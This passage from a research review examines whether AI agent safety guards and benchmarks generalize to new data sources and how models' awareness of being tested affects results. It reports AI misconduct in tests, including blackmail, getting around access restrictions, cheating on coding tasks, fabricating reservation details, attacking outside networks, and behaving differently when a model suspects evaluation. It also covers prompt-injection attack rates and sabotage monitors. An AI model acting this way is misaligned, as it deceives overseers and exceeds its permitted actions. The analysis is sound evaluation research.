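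Other kinds of training data unlike the test scenarios also helped. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding tool definitions and more varied instructions to ordinary chat-based safety training made scores on the scenarios improve faster, even though the tools were of no use for the tasks. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the models' intended behaviour before the usual alignment training. Two models given identical alignment training could then adopt different values, depending on the documents. How well safety training carries over may therefore depend a lot on what the model learned beforehand.

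### Guards on websites they have not seen

The most encouraging results for guards come from *WebGuard* (2025). Zheng, Liao and colleagues had trained annotators explore 193 real websites and label 4,939 possible actions as safe, low-risk or high-risk. Using a search bar is safe, adding an item to a cart is low-risk, and posting a public review is high-risk. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to predict these labels from a screenshot, and tested it on four sets of actions:

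| Test actions | Accuracy before training | After | High-risk actions caught, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| New actions on familiar websites | 39.0% | 86.7% | 83.2% |
| New websites on familiar subjects | 42.8% | 87.8% | 90.2% |
| Rarely visited websites | 26.6% | 84.6% | 86.0% |
| New subjects (social and entertainment) | 38.3% | 75.2% | 66.8% |

The guard's accuracy did not drop on new websites about familiar subjects. It also did well on rarely visited sites, though that test has only 143 actions. On new subjects, its accuracy was 11.5 points lower than on familiar websites, and it missed a third of the high-risk actions. The new subjects don't seem to be harder, since the untrained model did about equally well on both sets and GPT-4o, working from text, did 12 points better on the new subjects. The drop therefore probably comes from the lack of training on those subjects, and it is small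 compared with the 37 points that training added.

The good result on new websites depends on the screenshots. Zheng and colleagues trained a similar model on a text description of each page, and its accuracy fell from 79.4% on familiar websites to 64.2% on new ones. Before training, the text model had scored about the same on both (43.1% and 40.8%), so here too the gap appeared with training. It isn't clear why training on screenshots generalized so much better.

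WebGuard may also have fewer artifacts than most of the datasets above, because nobody designed the websites to fit a risk label. The guards still make mistakes that seem to come from shortcuts. Scale AI, which helped create the dataset, notes that trained models may flag a checkout button as high-risk even when clicking it doesn't complete a purchase.

### A safety system that learns on the job

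*SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the agent fixed while the safety system around it learns. The system consists of a guard and a set of written rules, permissions and lessons from past tasks. It updates the written part after each task and later retrains the guard on what it has accumulated. Cheng and colleagues trained the system on 1,024 tasks from two benchmarks, ASB and Agent-SafetyBench, then froze it for testing. The table compares the trained system with a version that kept its initial rules and guard. "Safe and done" is the share of tasks the agent completed without an unsafe outcome.

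| Test | Initial version: unsafe | Safe and done | After learning: unsafe | Safe and done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASB, four new scenarios | 20.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 88.0% |
| Agent-SafetyBench, new tasks | 17.0% | 67.0% | 23.0% | 59.0% |
| AgentDojo | 0.0% | 20.8% | 0.0% | 28.3% |

On ASB, the initial version was mostly safe because the agent got almost nothing done. After learning, the agent completed most of its tasks with no unsafe outcomes. On Agent-SafetyBench, learning made the results somewhat worse, although that test has only 100 tasks. A further round of guard training brought the unsafe rate back to 17%, with 65% of tasks completed safely.

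The learning used no data from AgentDojo or AgentHarm, so these are the held-out tests. On AgentDojo, the initial version already had no unsafe outcomes, so safety could not improve. The percentages are consistent with a test of 53 tasks, which would make the gain in safe completions four tasks. An ordinary fixed guard reached the same safe-completion rate, 28.3%, with no unsafe outcomes. On AgentHarm, accuracy rose from 45.3% to 48.2%, compared with 44.5% for the fixed guard.

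Cheng and colleagues also built these outside tests from examples that a version of the underlying agent had failed. Almost any change to the agent will look like an improvement on such examples, so the agent's score without protection (12.4% on AgentHarm) is a poor baseline. The comparison with the initial version is fairer and shows a small gain.

The retrained guard also improved on other groups' records, but by far less than the 86 points it gained on new ASB scenarios. It got 810 of ATBench's 1,000 records right, up from 802, and its F1 on R-Judge rose from 85.8% to 86.2%. On both benchmarks it caught more unsafe records but also raised more false alarms.

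### How separate were the sources?

The studies mean different things by "new". Only two of them test on whole datasets or benchmarks that other groups made:

| Study | Held out | Still shared with training |
|---|---|---|
| Fomin | Whole datasets, mostly from different makers | Some benign prompts and some kinds of attack |
| Slutzky and colleagues, language model | Kinds of task | Benchmark, software and teacher |
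| Kutasov and colleagues | Kinds of situation | Company, constitution and Claude as writer |
| *WebGuard* | Websites or subjects | Annotators, labelling tool and risk definitions |
| Cheng and colleagues, ASB | Scenarios | Benchmark, style of attack and scoring |
| Cheng and colleagues, AgentDojo and AgentHarm | Whole benchmarks from other groups | General types of attack |

Each website is a new source in the sense that different people designed it. But if WebGuard's annotators shared a mistaken idea of what is risky, a guard could learn the mistake and still score well on every website in the dataset.

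Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts, all of them benign, had exact copies in another dataset, so a detector could have seen some "held-out" prompts in training. Fomin also tried leaving out every dataset of one kind at a time. With both AdvBench and HarmBench left out, the detector caught 44.6% of their harmful requests, down from 71.1% when only one was left out, apparently because training on either dataset helped it catch requests from the other. For jailbreaks and indirect injections, leaving out the whole category instead of one dataset made a difference of only about one point.

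A system can also work on one kind of new source and fail on another. Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, trained a network to predict whether an agent's run would succeed, given a few labelled runs of the same task. The study measured task success, not safety. When the runs came from an agent model missing from training, the average AUC was .795 after training on one other model and .835 after training on two, close to the AUC of about .86 for models seen in training. On a benchmark missing from training, the network did no better than an untrained one, however many other benchmarks it had trained on.

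## Which of the earlier lessons apply to generated agent safety data?

Earlier research on language and images suggests five habits for people who build or read agent safety benchmarks: running a partial-input baseline, checking whether a model can tell the sources apart, holding out whole domains, deciding how to choose models before testing them, and distrusting fixes that target a single cue. Each lesson depended on particular conditions and carries over to generated agent data where those conditions hold, though sometimes in a different form.

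### Baselines that see part of a record

The hypothesis-only baseline was a good test of SNLI because the writers knew the label before they wrote each hypothesis, and because a hypothesis alone should not determine the label. Most scenario generators, including ATBench's, meet the first condition. BraveGuard is an exception because its team labelled runs only after they finished.

Agent data often does not meet the second condition. If a user asks an agent to commit fraud, the request alone may be enough to judge the run unsafe, so a baseline given only the requests should do well. A high score from only the tool names or the length of the record is harder to justify. It therefore makes sense to run several partial-input baselines on agent data and to estimate beforehand how well a sensible judge could do with each part, perhaps by testing people on the same parts.

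Demirkiran and Ernstberger found that a baseline that shouldn't work can detect attacks in LinuxArena, a collection of agent runs in live software environments. They examined 576 distinct runs, of which 176 contained an attack and 400 were honest. Ranking the runs by average shell command length, with shorter commands treated as more suspicious, gave an AUC of .910. But a monitor built on Claude Opus 4.6 doesn't seem to depend on this cue. Among runs with commands of roughly similar length, the monitor's scores still had an AUC of .896, compared with .607 for length.

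### Telling sources apart and leaving them out

Researchers were surprised that classifiers could tell which dataset a photograph came from, because they had expected huge web collections to look alike. A high score on the same test would add little for generated text, since classifiers can usually identify the model that wrote a reply. As with the X-rays, a recognisable source does harm when it predicts the label, so it is more useful to check the share of unsafe records from each source and each guard's score within each source.

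That check has to cover how each class was made as well as the dataset's name. In the part of LinuxArena with monitor scores, people wrote all 74 attacks and Claude Opus produced all 200 honest runs, so a guard could separate the classes by learning to recognise human work.

Telling sources apart is also a way to measure how closely an agent test resembles real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulated deployment built from 54,218 tasks that employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI kept each conversation up to the last turn and had the new model write that turn, while another language model imitated the tools. A judge model then compared the simulated ending with the original and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulation 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart. This is a good result, but OpenAI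 only prompted the judge and did not train it for the task. Liu and He's trained network was far better than people at telling datasets apart, so a classifier trained on these endings might also do much better than the judge.

Testing on a held-out domain can't reveal a cue that the domain shares with the training data, as MultiNLI's new genres showed. This problem is severe in generated data, because a single generator can supply any number of topics, tool suites and companies and may leave the same cues in all of them. Using LinuxArena, Demirkiran and Ernstberger trained a simple classifier on short strings of characters, leaving out one of the ten software environments at a time. Its AUC on the missing environment was never below .900. The high scores probably reflect how people collected the runs, which made attacks differ from honest runs in similar ways in every environment, rather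 than a general ability to recognise sabotage.

Variants of a scenario are even less independent. Anthropic withheld full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a suite of tests about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. It explained, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), that the suite consisted of many similar versions of three core scenarios and that the model had often remarked that it was being tested.

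For generated data, a held-out source should differ in its generator, prompts, list of risks and labellers. The software around the agent can matter too. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, describes how the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea built separate pipelines for the same 12 office and customer-service scenarios. They tested three models, each on Singapore's six scenarios and on Korea's six, which gives six comparisons between the pipelines. In five, the share of runs that were both fully correct and fully safe differed by less than five points. In the sixth, it was 58% in Singapore's pipeline and 35% in Korea's. Nearly all of that difference came from correctness, since 100% and 98% of the runs were fully safe.

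AI companies already apply this lesson to some extent. OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak sets from an attacker model that had supplied no training data. It also wrote some of its alignment tests after GPT-6 Astra had finished training, so Astra cannot have learned the answers to them. In one of these tests, the agent runs into a restriction while working, such as an "access denied" error. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to get around the restriction in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%. However, OpenAI designed both the training and the tests, so a mistaken idea of good behaviour could affect both.

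### Choosing models and repairing data

In DomainBed, the rule for choosing a model changed the scores more than the choice of method did. Developers of guards choose checkpoints and hyperparameters too, along with the prompt, the filters, the version of the generator and the threshold for blocking, and they can make any of these choices by looking at test results. The best threshold for Fomin's detectors varied widely between datasets, so the choice of threshold alone could decide a comparison.

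Generating a fresh test set after choosing the model removes the luck involved in picking the best of many scores, but the new records still contain the generator's cues. A sounder procedure is to choose the model on one outside source and score it on another, as *WILDS* did with separate groups of cameras.

Smaller studies can also decide part of their procedure in advance. Demirkiran and Ernstberger selected their 64 AgentDojo steps and wrote the edits before running any guard on the edited versions. They had already seen the labels and some earlier guard results, so they do not call the test preregistered.

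For a new guard, the equivalent of ERM is ordinary fine-tuning of the same model on the same records. Comparing the guard only with other teams' guards can't show whether the method or the data made the difference. A plain comparison can give disappointing results, as Fomin's did.

Repairs aimed at one cue fail when other cues carry the same information, as they also do in generated agent data. Fomin deleted 14 suspicious features from a detector, and its score hardly changed. Cues can also have opposite effects. Rewording AgentDojo's tag made Claude Haiku 4.5 block less often, and replacing the tool names made it block more often. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger made both edits together, its blocking rate changed by only −2.6 points (95% range −9.0 to +3.0). An auditor who had tried only the combined edit might have concluded that neither cue affected Haiku. Applying this lesson means editing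 cues both singly and together, then testing the repaired guard on a source not used in the repair.

### Reading the results from three outside sources

Suppose a developer trains a guard on records from one scenario generator. Its accuracy on new records from that generator rises from 0.75 to 0.95. The developer then tests the guard on three independent sources, both before and after the training:

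| Test data | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own generator | 0.75 | 0.95 | +0.20 |
| Source A | 0.76 | 0.80 | +0.04 |
| Source B | 0.75 | 0.74 | −0.01 |
| Source C | 0.59 | 0.62 | +0.03 |

The scores after training can easily mislead without the scores from before training. Training lowered the guard's score only on source B, yet its final score there, 0.74, is higher than on source C. The final score on source C is the worst, 33 points below the score on the guard's own generator, but the guard was already 16 points worse there before training, and training helped slightly.

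The average gain on the outside sources is

$$\bar{d} = \frac{0.04 - 0.01 + 0.03}{3} = 0.02$$

The three gains differ from this average by 0.02, −0.03 and 0.01, so their standard deviation is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{0.02^2 + (-0.03)^2 + 0.01^2}{3-1}} \approx 0.0265$$

With three sources there are two degrees of freedom, for which the t-distribution gives a multiplier of 4.30. The 95% interval is

$$0.02 \pm 4.30 \times \frac{0.0265}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 0.02 \pm 0.07$$

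The expected change on another source of this kind could therefore be anywhere from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 9, so the developer can't tell whether the training helps on new sources. But even a gain of 9 points would be less than half of the 20 points gained on the guard's own generator, so most of that gain did not carry over.

Now suppose each source has 10,000 records. Someone who pools all 30,000 and treats them as independent gets an interval of about ±0.007, which makes the gain of 0.02 look certain. That interval answers a narrower question, namely how much the guard improved on these three sources. It leaves out how much the gain varies from one source to another. If $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true gains across sources, and $\sigma^2/n$ is the error variance from having only $n$ records in each, the average over $k$ sources has variance

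$$\text{Var}(\bar{d}) = \frac{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n}{k}$$

A larger $n$ shrinks only the second term. Even with a million records per source, the developer would have only three gains, each known almost exactly. More sources shrink both terms. If the gains kept the same spread, five sources would give an interval of about ±0.033 and ten would give ±0.019, just narrow enough to distinguish a gain of 0.02 from zero.

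The calculation also assumes that the sources are independent and that their gains roughly follow a normal distribution, which is impossible to confirm from three numbers. If sources A and C used the same generator and prompts, it would be safer to count them as one source with a gain of 0.035. With two sources, the multiplier is 12.7 and the interval becomes about ±0.29, which is so wide that it provides almost no information. For the same reason, 50 tool suites from one generator would give a precise estimate for the next tool suite from that generator, but little information about anyone else's data.

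### Where the comparison with older benchmarks breaks down

Some cues in agent data are real evidence, unlike the word "sleeping", which can't show whether a sentence contradicts a premise the reader hasn't seen. A mark of untrusted content, for instance, gives a guard good reason to look closely at what the agent does next. In the AgentDojo data, blocking every step with the INFORMATION tag in its history would catch every unsafe step but wrongly block 37% of the safe ones, for an F1 of .687. Whether a guard should use the tag depends on where it will be deployed. A company's software might tag all outside content, and a guard could then rely on the tag to identify that content. But those tags would also surround harmless web pages, whereas AgentDojo's surround text planted by an attacker. A guard that had learned from the benchmark to treat the tag as a sign of an attack would raise many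 false alarms.

The models in the older studies had also trained on the data whose quirks they exploited. Many guards are general-purpose models with a prompt, and they have not fitted the benchmark unless it leaked into their training data. For such a guard, the distinction between a same-source split and a held-out source does not have its usual meaning, because the guard trained on neither. It can still react to the wording of the records. Haiku was only prompted, yet meaningless tool names lowered its accuracy. By contrast, Demirkiran and Ernstberger ran a compressed copy of TS-Guard, which had trained on labelled tool calls, and rewording the tag changed its decision on only 3 of the 64 steps. Because a prompted model's sensitivity does not come from the benchmark, it may appear on every new source with oddly named tools.

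Another difference is that agents face attackers, who look for inputs on which the agent fails and can try more than once. SNLI's workers were not trying to defeat a deployed system, so average accuracy on new sentences was a reasonable measure. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of hidden instructions in its automated tests. If every attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker making 15 attempts would succeed at least once about 3% of the time. On 1,810 attacks selected by the security company Gray Swan, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two sets of attacks differ, so the gap between 3% and 8.5% doesn't measure the effect of persistence alone, but a single-attempt average understates what a determined attacker can do. Attackers can also read published benchmarks. Demirkiran and Ernstberger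 suggest keeping some groups of test data hidden and regularly changing the format of the rest.

The analogy is weakest for tests in which an agent acts, because the agent has no label to guess. The closest equivalent to a constant policy is doing nothing, which a benchmark can reward by accident. Baek and colleagues therefore marked a safety criterion "not applicable" when the agent never reached the step where it could have leaked anything. For one model in Korea's pipeline, this applied to 67 of 350 criteria. The model met 227 of the other 283, or 80%. Counting the 67 untested criteria as safe would have raised its score to 84%.

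However, an agent can try to guess what the test rewards. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark in which models control a simulated robot, one model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be the correct behaviour. It then decided that "the eval probably wants the pour done" and poured.

### Models that recognise a test

A classifier that recognised its dataset used this information like any other cue, without inferring that it was being tested. Current language models can infer that they are being tested, and may then behave differently than they would in real use. OpenAI likens tests on which models reason about how they will be graded to tests that the models saw in training.

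Researchers measure this awareness by reading the model's reasoning or by examining its internal activity. The second method can detect awareness that a model never expresses, and Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 did not always express it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports Anthropic's figures for the later Mythos 5.2. These figures include only transcripts in which the internal evidence connects the model's belief that it is being tested to a concrete choice.

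| Model | Setting | Runs with signs of awareness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning effort | Apollo Research's tests of deception and sabotage | 50.6% | Reasoning |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated Codex tasks | 9.6% | Reasoning |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated Codex tasks | 2.8% | Reasoning |
| Several models | Real Codex tasks | 0.76% | Reasoning |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's automated audits | 43% | Internal activity |
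| Several models | Hazardous robot tasks, single-turn | 19% | Reasoning |
| Several models | Hazardous robot tasks, continuous control | 6% | Reasoning |

The methods differ too much for a ranking. The Codex rows are the most comparable, and they suggest that building a test from real work makes it less obvious. Even so, Astra became suspicious far more often than the models doing the original work.

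A model may be able to recognise a test even if it doesn't mention being tested. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested four Claude models as research agents inside an imaginary AI company. None spontaneously sabotaged the research in any of the 297 scenarios, but when asked, all four could reliably distinguish the scenarios from deployment data. An earlier paper, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), had reported that models could not reliably distinguish the institute's simulated trajectories from real ones. Because the four Claude models could make the distinction, the institute can't rule out that they behaved well because they recognised the test.

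These figures all measure how often models recognise a test. As with the tags and tool names, showing that recognition changes behaviour requires further evidence. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. This is a correlation, and the episodes that aroused suspicion may also have had the most obvious hazards. In the Codex simulation, Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. The reduction was about the same, 57%, when OpenAI excluded the tasks on which either model had mentioned being tested. Astra's lower rate therefore doesn't seem to depend on awareness that it expressed, but this comparison can't rule out an effect of unexpressed awareness.

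Experiments that change only what the model believes are more informative. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes a small one, which added one line to a programming task that tempts models to cheat. The line stated that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate dropped from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, went from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days and changed a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

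The line announced a test but also hinted that the test was about conduct, and that hint may be the important part. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose of the evaluation raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered it. The size of such effects has varied across other experiments. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which doing so had little effect on open models' answers.

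Recognising a test does not always improve a model's behaviour. All six models that Hsu and Arnesen studied did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real situations, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misjudged what the test was about. Baek and colleagues saw an agent fail to open a flight-booking site, conclude that it was in a demonstration, and put made-up reservation details in the calendar. Subtracting a fixed amount from every safety score would therefore correct some scores and make others less accurate.

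The UK institute's tests of Astra show how hard such results can be to interpret. The institute gave the model difficult hacking exercises in a simulated network that appeared to have internet access by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. It often considered that the network might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that the network is simulated, the results are much weaker evidence of danger in real use.

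Models can also be wrong about whether they are in a simulation. Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The same outside partner built the tests in all four incidents, so they are closer to one observation than four for estimating how often this would happen elsewhere.
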